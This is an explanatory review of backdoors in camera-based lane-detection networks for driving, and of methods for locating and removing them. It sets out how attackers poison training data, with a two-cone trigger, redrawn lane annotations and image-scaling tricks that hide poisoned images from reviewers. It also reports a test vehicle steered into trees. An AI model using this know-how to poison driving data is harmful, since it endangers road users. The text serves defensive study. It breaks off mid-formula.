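# Backdoors in lane-detection networks for autonomous driving, and the difficulty of locating them

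## Lane-detection networks and what a backdoor in one is

Lane detection means finding the lines that bound a vehicle's lane, and the lanes beside it, in the image from a forward-facing camera. Since about 2017 the leading methods have been neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learned from examples. A backdoor in such a network is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen object or pattern, called the trigger, comes into the camera's view. The network then outputs lanes that are not there. This creates two separate problems for a developer. Detection is deciding whether a network contains a backdoor. Localization here means identifying the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, rather than finding the vehicle on a map.

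### What goes in and what comes out

A lane detector receives one colour image and returns a list. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, write the output for an image x as

f(x) = [(l₁, e₁), (l₂, e₂), …, (lₙ, eₙ)]

where lᵢ is a sequence of points tracing the i-th lane and eᵢ is a flag, 1 if that lane exists and 0 if it does not. "Lane" in this literature mostly means a boundary line, not the strip of road between two lines. Designers usually fix the heights of the points in advance, so the network only has to supply a horizontal position at each height. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane*, use 72 heights for their model LaneATT, which makes a lane little more than a column of 72 numbers.

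Lane detection differs from image classification, where most research on backdoors began. A classifier picks one label from a fixed set, and that label is either right or wrong. A lane detector locates lane lines in an image, so a backdoor has no single label to flip, and the error can range from two pixels to half the width of the road.

### Four families of detector

In *WIP*, Sato and Chen (2022) sort lane-detection methods into four families by how they turn pixels into lane lines, and the same four appear in much of the work on backdoors.

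Segmentation networks classify every pixel as lane line or background. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presented SCNN, which produces a probability map for each of four markings and a value for whether each marking exists. A later step finds the strongest response in each map at every 20th row and joins those positions into a curve. Much of the computation is spent on road surface and sky because most pixels are background, and Tabelini and colleagues report that SCNN ran at only 7.5 frames per second.

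Row-wise classification saves most of that effort. Lane lines run roughly along the direction of travel, so each one should cross a given row of the image about once. The network divides the row into cells and, for each lane, picks the cell most likely to contain it. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) presents a version that runs at more than 300 frames per second.

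Anchor-based networks start from a set of straight virtual lines, called anchors, laid across the image, each with an origin on the image border and an angle. LaneATT, a regular target of the backdoor experiments, is one such network. For each of 1,000 anchors, it gathers the image features along the line and adds information from the other anchors, which helps when a lorry hides one of the markings. It then predicts the probability that the anchor corresponds to a real lane, the horizontal distance between anchor and lane at each height, and the lane's length. Finally, it removes near-duplicate predictions.

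Polynomial networks return only the coefficients of a curve, for instance the a, b, c and d in x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where y is the height in the image. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *PolyLaneNet*, reached 115 frames per second this way. This approach is less accurate because most roads in the training data are close to straight, which biases the predictions towards straight lines. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, still rated curve-based methods as suboptimal because the coefficients are hard to learn.

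The newest taxonomy, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), has a fifth family called keypoint-based methods. These methods find scattered points along the markings and then group them into lines.

### TuSimple and CULane

Most experiments use one or both of two public datasets. TuSimple, released in 2017, contains images of US highways with up to five lane markings each. It has 3,626 training and 2,782 test examples, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Traffic is light and the lane markings are clear. The usual score is the share of lane points that a network places close enough to the annotated ones. By 2022, good detectors had similar scores on TuSimple. Sato and Chen list 96.53% for SCNN, 95.87% for the row-wise model and 95.63% for LaneATT, while PolyLaneNet scored much lower, at 88.62%.

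CULane is larger and harder than TuSimple. Pan and colleagues put cameras on six vehicles in Beijing, recorded more than 55 hours of driving and extracted 133,235 frames, of which 88,880 are for training and 34,680 for testing. They class 72.3% of the scenes as challenging. The scoring is also stricter, because it treats lines as bands 30 pixels wide and counts a prediction as correct only if its band overlaps the true one sufficiently. SCNN has an F1 score, which combines missed lanes with false ones, of 71.6 on CULane. This is therefore not directly comparable with its 96.53% on TuSimple.

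CULane's annotators drew lane lines even where a car hid the marking or traffic had worn the paint away, inferring the position from context. This is sensible, because a vehicle needs to know where the lane runs even when the paint isn't visible. However, a line with no visible paint beneath it is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering, which makes a false annotation harder to recognize.

### Where lane detection sits in a vehicle

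In a conventional driving system, the list of points goes to a planning module, which plans a path midway between the two lines of the vehicle's own lane and passes it to the steering control. Sato and Chen connected lane detectors in this way to openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. Any error in the lines becomes an error in the path, and the consequences depend on what else in the vehicle can override that path.

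They also depend on how much authority the function has. A lane departure warning only alerts the driver. An emergency lane-keeping system, as defined in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), combines such a warning with a brief steering or braking correction. Lane centring steers continuously while the driver supervises. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, describe a system in primary control of the vehicle for extended periods. A fully autonomous car also needs lane positions to change lanes and overtake.

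It is less clear than it was a few years ago how many vehicles still run a separate lane-detection network. The European Union has required lane keeping in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2024 (The Sofia Globe, *EU's new rules on vehicle safety to come into effect*, 2024), and a United Nations regulation based on the European one took effect on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission noted in 2021 that existing emergency lane-keeping systems work by detecting lane markings, so it does not require them to operate where there are none. This shows that the systems detect lane markings, but not that they use a separate neural network to do so.

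Manufacturers are moving to end-to-end networks, which go from camera images to a driving path without an explicit list of lanes. Tesla replaced its modular code with such an architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Since 2021, Comma.ai has shipped models that make no reference to lane lines. In its 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, a network still predicts lane lines, but only for visualization, so a backdoor that bent only those lines would change the display but not the steering. Papers from 2022 that cite openpilot and the Tesla Model S as users of lane-detection networks are out of date on this point.

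Some designs, such as NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, use an end-to-end network for the core driving and run a classical safety stack in parallel. NVIDIA does not say whether that stack contains a lane detector, although an undated post on its developer site describes MapNet, a network that detects lane lines and road edges for use in planning and control. Separate lane detectors have probably become less common in the most ambitious systems but remained in use in the assistance functions that the law now requires.

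### Planting a backdoor

The most common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means altering a small share of the training images or their annotations. An attacker takes a few of a developer's thousands of correctly annotated road images, adds the trigger to each (in the first published attack on lane detectors, two traffic cones in a particular arrangement), and redraws the lines so that a road bending right has lanes bending left. The developer then trains the network on the whole collection. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all the examples, without distinguishing false annotations from true ones. The simplest way to fit both kinds is to predict lanes that follow the road when the cones are absent and lanes that bend left when they are present.

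In the notation above, the finished network gives the correct f(x) for an ordinary image x and a wrong answer for the same image with the trigger in it. The points may be in the wrong place, a real lane may be missing from the list, or the list may include a lane that does not exist. Ordinary testing will not reveal these errors because the test images do not contain the trigger. The network's clean accuracy, its score on inputs without the trigger, therefore stays where the developer expects it to be. Liao and colleagues give this as the main reason such attacks are difficult to detect. The number of images involved can also be small, since one percent of the TuSimple training set is 36 images.

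All four families learn from the same kind of annotation, a set of lines on an image, so an attacker who corrupts the annotations does not need to know which kind of network the developer will train. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, required their attack to work without this knowledge. In a later attack, however, Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which model the victim will deploy.

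### Points of entry

An attacker still has to get the altered material to the developer. Han and colleagues point to annotation as a way to do this. Drawing lane lines on tens of thousands of images is slow, so developers commonly hire outside firms to do it, and a dishonest firm, or a data vendor further up the supply chain, could add false examples. An attacker could also alter the copy of a public dataset that a developer downloads.

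When training is outsourced, a malicious contractor can do more than tamper with a few images, because the contractor controls the data, the training procedure and the final weights.

A backdoor could also come from weights that someone else has already trained. Sato and Chen obtained the weights for all four of their lane detectors from the models' authors or from public websites, which is normal practice in research. Developers also reuse parts of networks, as Pan and colleagues did when they copied the starting weights of SCNN's first 13 convolution layers from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either set of weights. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, cite work in which backdoors planted during pre-training carry over to different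 later tasks, so a developer with flawless lane data could in principle still inherit one.

### The difference from an adversarial example

An adversarial example also makes a network fail, but the attacker leaves the network unmodified and searches for an input that it handles badly despite being trained without tampering. Sato and Chen tested two kinds on their four detectors in simulated highway driving: a patch that resembled dirty road surface, with a pattern computed to mislead the network, and a plain white line drawn on the road. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the car more than 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the lane line. The white line sent the car in the intended direction in 90% of scenarios with LaneATT and 30% with PolyLaneNet. These figures should be discounted somewhat because, even without an attack, the simulated car strayed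 that far from the human driver's path in 5 to 30% of cases, depending on the detector.

An attacker planting a backdoor has to act earlier than one mounting an adversarial attack, because they need access to the data or the weights before the vehicle is on the road. But they can choose any trigger, including an object that no network trained without tampering would react to. More importantly for defence, a backdoor is something a person added to the weights, which gives a developer a reason to look for it there. An adversarial attack exploits a weakness that came from ordinary training, so there is no planted component to remove.

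### Layers and neurons

The lane detectors above are built on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. The first layer receives three grids of numbers, for the red, green and blue in each pixel. It contains a set of kernels, each a small block of weights a few pixels wide and a few high. A kernel slides across the image. At every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and, typically, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is a new grid, or channel, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern. For kernel k this is

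Aₖ = max(0, bₖ + Σ꜀ Wₖ,꜀ ∗ X꜀)

where the X꜀ are the incoming grids, Wₖ,꜀ the kernel's weights for each of them, bₖ a constant, and ∗ the sliding multiplication. The next layer takes all of these channels as its input and repeats the operation with kernels of its own. Kernels in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger arrangements such as a stretch of lane line or a wheel.

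In research on locating backdoors in these networks, a neuron is one kernel together with the channel it produces, though some researchers, such as Pan and colleagues, use the word for a single position within a channel. The definition affects the size of the search. LaneATT extracts features with a ResNet, a standard convolutional design, and even the smaller ResNets have several thousand kernels.

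During training, poisoned images adjust the same kernel weights as clean ones. The network's response to a trigger, such as a pair of cones, may end up concentrated in a few kernels or spread thinly across many that also help detect real lanes. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger therefore has thousands of channels to examine and no image that would activate the relevant ones.

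## 2017–2022: Finding the neurons behind a backdoor in image classifiers

Research on locating backdoors began with image classifiers, and much of it goes back to a finding in *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned the training data of several networks and found neurons that seemed to respond only to the trigger. This led to the belief, which shaped the next five years of work, that a backdoor sits in a few neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use, and that a developer can therefore find and remove those neurons.

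### The evidence from BadNets

The simplest of these networks classified handwritten digits. Its trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. In one version of the attack, the network was trained to label each triggered digit as the next one up. It did this for more than 99% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images was slightly lower than that of a network trained without tampering. When Gu and colleagues displayed the 16 kernels of the first layer as images, some appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

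One kernel can easily detect a pixel that never moves. A sticker on a traffic sign appears at many sizes and angles, which is closer to what a road camera sees. Gu and colleagues trained a sign detector to misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was stuck to them, and it did so for about 90% of signs with this trigger. They found no first-layer kernels dedicated to the trigger in their sign detectors, and suggest that such networks build their response to it over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer of one detector, trained to give a random wrong class when the trigger was present, they found three groups of neurons that were active only in the trigger's presence. The trigger did not change the average activity of the other neurons.

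They also intervened on those neurons, which gives better evidence than a difference in averages. After they retrained the detector's final layers on Swedish signs, the same neurons still responded to the trigger, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. Amplifying the inputs to the three groups lowered accuracy on triggered signs to as little as 30.8%, so these neurons contributed to the wrong answers. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%, which suggests that the neurons were partly involved in classifying clean signs too.

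### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

Two of the three researchers turned the observation into a defence. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, argue that a network can only learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy if it has capacity to spare. The backdoor should then occupy neurons that the ordinary task leaves idle. To find them, the defender runs N clean images through the network and computes each neuron's average activation,

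sₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(xᵢ)

where Aₖ(xᵢ) is the output of neuron k for image xᵢ, averaged over the positions in its channel. The defender prunes neurons from the lowest score upwards and stops when clean accuracy has dropped too far. This requires some clean images but no knowledge of the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tried pruning the last convolutional layer of three networks, which recognized faces (with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger), spoken digits and traffic signs. When they stopped at a 4% loss in clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. This is a respectable repair but a very coarse way to locate the backdoor, because the success rate collapsed only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. Many of those neurons were also idle on triggered images and had nothing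 to do with the backdoor.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues showed that their starting assumption can fail, because an attacker can make clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. In the speech and sign networks, they confined both kinds of activity to between 3% and 15% of the layer. A defender who prunes quiet neurons from such a network at first removes only decoys. In the face network, clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time the attack began to fail. Neurons can be shared in this way because a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds, not just on whether it responds, or can work by suppressing neurons that ordinary images activate. The quiet, dedicated neurons in BadNets were therefore a product of how those networks were trained, and an attacker who knows about pruning can avoid creating them.

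Fine-Pruning prunes the network first and then fine-tunes it on clean images. Fine-tuning alone often fails because a neuron that is inactive on every clean image has a gradient of zero, so further training leaves its weights unchanged. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into neurons that are active on clean images, fine-tuning changes their weights. The combination reduced the attack's success rate to 2% or less for faces and speech under both kinds of attack, but only to 29% and 37% for traffic signs, where any wrong class counted as a success. When the backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task, the repair worked without anyone identifying which neurons were responsible.

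### A reconstructed trigger for each class

A defender who had the trigger could simply compare each neuron's activation with and without it. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed reconstructing one from the network. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut, since a small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class, whereas reaching any other class takes a larger change. For each class y they search for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel:

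x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

minimize ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m| over m and Δ

The first term is small when the altered images x′ end up in class y, and the second keeps the mask small. The constant λ balances the two. They repeat the search for every class and look for a mask much smaller than the rest. Their anomaly index is the distance of a mask's size from the median, divided by the typical distance from the median, and they treat anything above 2 as suspicious. All six infected networks in their tests had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The search is slow when there are many classes, taking 5.2 hours for a face-recognition network with 1,283.

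After obtaining a trigger, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activation rose when the trigger was added to clean images. The backdoor still worked when they kept only the top 1% and switched off all the others in that layer. This is perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence that few neurons carry a backdoor.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the same layer to bring the success rate close to zero in a network for German traffic signs, and this lowered clean accuracy by 5 percentage points. They attributed this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still pass the signal on once the top ones are gone. Although 1% of the neurons was enough to run the backdoor, removing them did not stop it. Anyone who wants to name "the neurons behind the backdoor" therefore has to decide whether they mean the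 1% that can run it or the roughly 30% that must be pruned to stop it. The result also depends on the layer. When they pruned the last convolutional layer instead, removing at most 8% of its neurons brought the success rate below 1% in all four of the networks they had poisoned themselves.

The ranking can only be as good as the reconstructed trigger. Two of the six networks came from earlier researchers who had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and for these the reconstruction looked quite different from the original. In one of them, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A developer who tested the repair with only the reconstructed trigger would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was mostly removed. The anomaly index also failed to expose the backdoor on traffic-sign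 images of 32 by 32 pixels once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a repair that doesn't require identifying neurons. They briefly retrained each of the six networks on images that carried the reconstructed trigger but had the correct labels, which reduced the attack's success rate to 6.7% or less in every network. Retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four networks they had poisoned themselves.

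*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also relies on a trigger's strong influence over the predicted class, but uses it to detect triggered images while the network is running. It overlays various other images on the incoming one and records the predictions. An ordinary image's predicted class should change with the overlay. If the predictions hardly change, and so have low entropy (a measure of how varied they are), the image probably contains a trigger. STRIP can flag a suspicious image for a developer, but it gives no information about neurons. Both methods also depend on a fixed list of classes, which a lane detector that returns coordinates does not have.

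### Neurons whose weights do the most harm

By 2021 attackers were using triggers that varied from image to image or resembled natural phenomena, and these were much harder to reconstruct. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, introduced a method, usually shortened to ANP, that does not require reconstructing the trigger. ANP alters the network instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by (1 + δₖ) and its constant term by (1 + ξₖ), where δₖ and ξₖ must stay between −ε and ε for a small ε. It then searches for the combination of changes that most increases the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, on clean images.

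Wu and Wang compared one clean network with two backdoored ones, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the same limit ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of these errors fell into the attacker's class even though no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the neurons that Fine-Pruning targets, whose output is near zero on clean images. A slight increase in such a neuron's weights and constant term can push its output above zero, and the later layers then respond as they would to the trigger.

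To decide what to prune, ANP gives each neuron a mask mₖ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and adjusts all the masks to minimize

α·L(m·W, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)·W, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the loss on clean images and the maximum is over all permitted δ and ξ. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second is high for as long as the network contains neurons that a small disturbance can exploit, so their masks shrink. Wu and Wang prune every neuron whose mask ends below 0.2. The network they used, ResNet-18, has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, and the small number of masks is why a few hundred images are enough to set them.

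With 500 clean images, ANP cut the success rate of five of six attacks to below 1% and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points. With the same images, Fine-Pruning left a success rate of 65% for an attack that blended a random pattern into the picture, and 21% and 32% for two attacks whose triggers changed with each image. The 2018 results had evidently depended on the simple triggers used at the time.

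A neuron can be sensitive to disturbance without being infected. When Wu and Wang searched for the worst disturbance in ten steps instead of one, at the same limit ε, ANP pruned more neurons against the blended trigger (296 instead of 233) but left the attack's success rate at 31% instead of 0.5%. Their explanation is that a stronger disturbance makes so many neurons look suspicious that the method can no longer pick out the infected ones. They also suspect that some sensitive neurons have nothing to do with the backdoor, since a clean network has them too. Pruning a few harmless neurons hardly matters for repair, but each one is a false positive when the goal is to locate the backdoor.

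One of their smaller experiments supports the idea that a backdoor can depend on very few neurons. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.43%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left it at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy far more. How concentrated a backdoor looks seems to depend partly on the layer being examined.

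Of the methods so far, ANP is the easiest to transfer to lane detection, because its formula doesn't involve classes and a lane detector's training loss could replace L. The developer would need that loss and some correctly annotated road images.

### Sensitivity computed from the weights alone

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, removed the need for images as well. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), starts from the size of the trigger. If nine pixels out of about a thousand can overturn a classification, some neuron must turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output. The mathematical measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. For neuron k in layer l, the constant has an upper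 bound that follows from the weights:

Lipₖ ≤ σ(Wₖ) · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ are the weights of the earlier layers, Wₖ those of the neuron itself, and σ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch its input. All neurons in a layer share the factors for the earlier layers, so only σ(Wₖ) is needed to compare them. CLP computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of these values within each layer and prunes every neuron for which

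σ(Wₖ) > μ + u·s

with u chosen by the developer.

Zheng and colleagues checked the reasoning on a network they had infected themselves. Because they knew the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't, they could measure how much adding it to an image changed each neuron's output. In some layers, the outputs of a few neurons changed by extremely large amounts, and most of these neurons also had unusually high bounds. This tests localization more directly than a fall in the success rate does, although they show it for only one attack on one network.

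Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. It took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. In the same tests, the average success rate was 39.3% after Fine-Pruning and 18.2% after ANP. ANP's average was high mostly because of one attack that moves every class to the next, which still succeeded 86% of the time. Wu and Wang had reported a success rate of less than 1% after ANP for a different attack that also targeted all the classes. Such differences make it hard to rank the methods from the papers that introduced them, because the researchers behind each new method choose the attacks and tune the older methods themselves.

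The weak point of CLP is the choice of u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for a larger set of images. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other network designs, although 3 to 4 worked reasonably well across all of them. A developer who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, and so can only use clean accuracy to tune u. There was also less room for error in choosing u against an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, possibly because the neurons involved had less extreme bounds. There is some reason to expect the same of a trigger like a pair of traffic cones, because it covers more of the image than a nine-pixel trigger and a neuron could respond to it without being exceptionally sensitive.

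Researchers continued to propose pruning criteria after 2022, for instance in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024). But the standard measures for defenses from Fine-Pruning to CLP were the attack success rate and clean accuracy after the repair. A low attack success rate shows that the pruned neurons included enough of the backdoor to disable it, but not how many of them were unrelated to the backdoor or how many infected neurons remain. Checking that requires networks whose infected neurons are known beforehand, and a public database of such networks appeared only in 2024.

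### Suspiciousness scores from software testing

Software engineers have a much older version of the problem. When a program fails some of its tests, they want to know which lines are to blame, and a common approach is to record which lines run during each test. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are suspicious. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this to neural networks by treating an active neuron as the equivalent of a line that has run. For each neuron they count four things over a set of test images:

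- a_f, the failed images on which it was active
- a_s, the successful images on which it was active
- n_f, the failed images on which it was inactive
- n_s, the successful images on which it was inactive

Two of the formulas they borrowed from software testing, named Tarantula and Ochiai, turn the counts into a score between 0 and 1:

Tarantula = [a_f/(a_f + n_f)] / [a_f/(a_f + n_f) + a_s/(a_s + n_s)]

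Ochiai = a_f / √[(a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s)]

Suppose a developer tests an infected classifier on 100 images. The network misclassifies the 10 that contain the trigger and classifies the other 90 correctly. Neuron P is active on 8 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes. Neuron Q is active on all 10 failures but also on 81 of the successes. For P, Tarantula gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 and Ochiai gives 8/√(10 × 17) = 0.61. For Q, the scores are 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 and 10/√(10 × 91) = 0.33. Both formulas rank P higher, even though Q is active on every failure, because Q is also active on most of the successes.

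A developer who doesn't know the trigger won't have the ten triggered images. Without them there are no failures, so a_f and n_f are both zero and both formulas become zero divided by zero. In practice a test set will contain some ordinary mistakes, and the scores will then point to neurons associated with those. Eniser and colleagues designed DeepFault for this use, to find neurons that training had left poorly adjusted, and did not test it on backdoors. A developer could use it to find a backdoor's neurons only after collecting some triggered images, perhaps with a run-time filter such as STRIP.

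They had no list of truly faulty neurons to compare against, so they tested the scores indirectly. They slightly altered correctly classified images to raise the activation of the ten most suspicious neurons, then measured how often the network still classified the images correctly. On one handwritten-digit network, accuracy fell to between 20% and 23%, compared with 75% when they chose the neurons at random. On CIFAR-10, a third formula did no better than random choice. The experiment shows that the high-scoring neurons influence the output, but not that they caused the original mistakes.

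Mutation testing deals with part of this weakness, because it changes the network and observes the effect. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called deepmufl that makes many altered copies of a trained network, for example by halving a neuron's weights or replacing the function that follows them. It then records which test results change. In its default setting, the score of a layer is the highest value, over all the alterations to that layer, of

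F / (F + P)

where F is the number of previously failed tests whose result changed and P is the number of previously passed ones. In their own small example, a two-layer network gets four of six tests wrong. Every alteration to the first layer affects only tests that the network had passed, so that layer scores 0. Replacing the output function in the second layer affects only failed tests, so that layer scores 1, and the output function was indeed the mistake.

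In its best setting, deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first for 53 of 109 real bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, while the best of four earlier tools found 30. It also works on networks that output numbers, treating two outputs as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance, and could in principle handle lane coordinates the same way. But it ranks layers rather than individual neurons, which is far too coarse to localize a backdoor. Ghanbari and colleagues also state that it cannot detect bugs that come from the training data, and a backdoor planted through poisoned images is such a bug.

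### What each method needs

These requirements largely determine which methods a developer could try on a lane detector without redesigning the method. The table describes the methods as published. For DeepFault and deepmufl, "trigger" means a set of images containing the trigger, because a backdoor causes no failed tests without them.

| Method | What it identifies | Output classes | Clean data | Trigger | Training loss |
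|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons quiet on clean images | No | Yes | No | Only for the fine-tuning step |
| Neural Cleanse | Infected class, then neurons | Yes | Yes | Reconstructs its own | Yes, a classification loss |
| STRIP | Triggered images, no neurons | Yes | Yes, to set a normal range | No | No |
| ANP | Neurons sensitive to weight changes | No | Yes, with annotations | No | Yes |
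| CLP | Neurons with unusually large weight norms | No | No | No | No |
| DeepFault | Neurons active mainly in failures | Yes, scores each class separately | Yes, with annotations | Yes | No |
| deepmufl | Layers whose alteration affects failures | No | Yes, with annotations | Yes | No |

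## 2022: The first backdoors in lane detectors, tested on real vehicles

In 2022, Han and colleagues published the first backdoors in lane detectors. They poisoned a dataset of highway images, trained four types of detector on it, and activated the backdoors with real traffic cones placed in front of two vehicles. One of these, a small unmanned ground vehicle, turned left where the road turned right and hit roadside trees.

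### Why attacks on classifiers did not carry over

To poison a classifier, an attacker typically pastes a pattern into some training images and changes their labels. Neither step transfers directly to lane detection. The images have no class label to switch, so the attacker has to decide which false lanes to annotate. The trigger also has to be a physical object, because someone at the roadside cannot edit the pixels in a passing car's camera. Researchers had already used physical triggers, but mostly against face recognition, with objects such as sunglasses that are unsuitable for a road.

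Clean-label poisoning, a subtler attack, also depends on classes. The attacker keeps the labels correct but adds faint noise that moves an image towards a different class, so a reviewer sees nothing wrong.

Han and colleagues also assume a limited attacker, who can alter only a small share of the images and has no control over training. They require the same kind of poisoned image to work on all four families of detector.

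### A trigger made of two traffic cones

The trigger has to look ordinary enough that neither a reviewer nor a passenger finds it odd, but be rare enough that the developer doesn't come across the backdoor during testing. Han and colleagues chose two traffic cones placed close together, one upright and one on its side, in the adjacent lane near the boundary. They searched common driving datasets and did not find this arrangement. For the poisoned images, they inserted the cones digitally and scaled them to suit the camera. On the road, the attacker sets out two real cones.

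They state that the backdoor appears only when both the arrangement and the position are right, but they report no tests with a single cone, with two upright cones, or with the same pair somewhere else. Those tests matter because a network could fit the poisoned images equally well by reacting to any cone, unless the training set also contains ordinary cones with correctly labelled lane lines. Such a backdoor would be easier to discover, since any test drive past roadworks might activate it. It would also be more dangerous to people the attacker was not targeting.

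### False annotations

In the first of their two attacks, poison-annotation, the attacker inserts the cones and redraws one lane boundary so that it leads into the lane on the left, leaving the other boundaries unchanged.

Anyone who looks at such an image can see that the line does not follow the paint, so the attacker relies on nobody looking. That is a reasonable expectation when few images are poisoned. Han and colleagues used as few as 20 among the 3,626 training images of TuSimple. If a developer checked a random 5% of the set, about 181 images, the chance of missing all 20 would be roughly 36%. Checking a quarter of the set would almost certainly turn up at least one, although the reviewer might take it for an honest mistake.

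### Images that change when the software shrinks them

Their second attack, clean-annotation, is designed to survive even a full review. It exploits the way training software usually shrinks images before the network receives them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) had shown that an attacker can alter a picture so that it looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) used this technique to hide backdoors in classifiers.

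Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why this works. Common shrinking methods calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. In their example, the software reduces a row of nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six have no effect. Someone can therefore determine the whole small image by changing only the pixels that affect it, while leaving most of the large image as it was.

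Han and colleagues start with a photograph of a road that bends right, annotated with correct lane lines. They alter it slightly so that shrinking it produces a photograph of a road that bends left, with the two cones in it. The annotation still describes the right-hand bend. A reviewer who opens the full-size image sees a normal road with correct lines and no cones, but the network receives the shrunken image and learns to associate the cones with the wrong direction. To activate the backdoor, the attacker only needs the cones, because shrinking an ordinary camera image doesn't change what it shows.

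Han and colleagues examined 21 open-source lane detectors and found that 20 shrank images with bilinear or bicubic scaling, two common methods that have this weakness. None used area scaling, which avoids it by giving every pixel of the original image equal weight.

The clean-annotation attack requires more knowledge than the poison-annotation attack. According to Quiring and colleagues, the attacker has to know both the shrinking method and the size of the small image. Han and colleagues discuss only the method, and suggest preparing poisoned images for each likely one. But their four detectors use four different input sizes, from 320 by 180 to 800 by 288 pixels, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector the developer will use would have to prepare images for every combination of method and size. The claim that the attack works without knowledge of the detector is therefore weaker for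 clean-annotation than for poison-annotation.

The disguise is probably also better for some detectors than for others, because it depends on the influential pixels being sparse, and they are sparser the more the software shrinks the image. PolyLaneNet reduces a TuSimple image to a quarter of its width and height, but LaneATT only halves them, so an attacker targeting LaneATT would have to change a larger share of the picture. Han and colleagues describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but report no test in which reviewers tried to spot them.

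### The rotation angle

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that end up in the wrong class. Han and colleagues argue that, for lane detectors, counting wrong lane points is a poor substitute, because two attacks can have the same count and very different effects on the vehicle. In an example from a draft of their paper, a network infected through clean-annotation still placed 89.1% of the lane points correctly on triggered images of left-hand bends. Its lines led in the wrong direction but left the road only beyond the cones, so by this measure the attack hardly worked.

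They therefore measure direction. Let S be the position of the vehicle, G the point midway between the far ends of the two true boundaries of its lane, and T the same point for the predicted boundaries. If **g** is the arrow from S to G and **t** the arrow from S to T, the rotation angle is

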